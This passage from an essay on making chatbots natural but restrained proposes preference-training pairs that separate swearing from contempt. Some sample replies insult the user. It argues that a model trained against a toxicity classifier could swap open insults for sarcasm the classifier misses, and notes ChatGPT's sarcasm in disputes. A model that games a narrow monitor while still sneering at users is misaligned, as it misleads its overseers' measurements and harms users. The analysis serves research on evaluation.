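Less mirroring can make a model more like people. Post-training reduced Llama's reuse of the other speaker's words, bringing it closer to the human rate, though this result concerns vocabulary and may not extend to hostility.

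Crudeness and contempt may also be separable in training. Developers could use direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of replies that differ mainly in the feature they want to change:

| Complaint | Better reply | Worse reply | Intended lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude but friendly | "Ha, shit, so I did. The damn thing's back." | "I apologise for the omission. I have restored the entry." | Relax when the user does |
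| Hostile without swearing | "Sorry, it's back in the second paragraph." | "It is back. A child would also have told me what to keep." | Don't return a sneer |
| Hostile and crude | "Shit, my mistake, it's back in." | "It's back in, you lazy shit." | Keep the swearing, drop the insult |

Both replies in the last row contain the same swear word, so the pair provides little training signal against swearing. If every better reply in the training data were formal, the model could learn that being calm means being formal. Nobody seems to have tested such pairs, and swearing and contempt might be harder to separate than they seem, because "shit" and contempt often occur together in the text that models learn from.

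### Hostility without rude words

The best objection to this is that a chatbot can seem restrained because the test can't detect its hostility. The reply "It's back in the second paragraph. I trust you can find it." is sneering but contains no rude words, so a toxicity classifier would probably score it near zero. A developer who trained a chatbot to minimize that score would be rewarding replies like this one.

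Suppose a chatbot answers 10% of hostile messages with an open insult and another 5% with sarcasm. Training against a classifier that detects only open insults might reduce open insults to 1% while sarcasm rises to 14%. Measured by the classifier, attacks on users would have fallen by 90%, but the chatbot would still be attacking users in response to 15% of hostile messages.

ChatGPT's frequent sarcasm in the disputes over parking and driving is some reason to take this seriously, because it shows that a model can often express contempt in polite-looking language. The study had no base model for comparison, so it doesn't prove that post-training turned swearing into sarcasm.

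Coldness is harder to judge. A terse reply like "It's back. Second paragraph." may be exactly what a busy user wants, and ChatGPT's Efficient personality, formerly called Robot, is for people who like such answers. The same reply could also be a way of punishing someone. If polite users get a full explanation and rude ones get four words for the same request, the chatbot is responding to their manner, even if no single reply is an attack.

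This objection is a good reason to distrust scores based on rude words, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can't be both restrained and natural. People who see the whole exchange can recognise sarcasm that a classifier misses, but they have their own biases. Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A panel that judges whether a chatbot has been condescending should therefore include people who speak like the chatbot's users.
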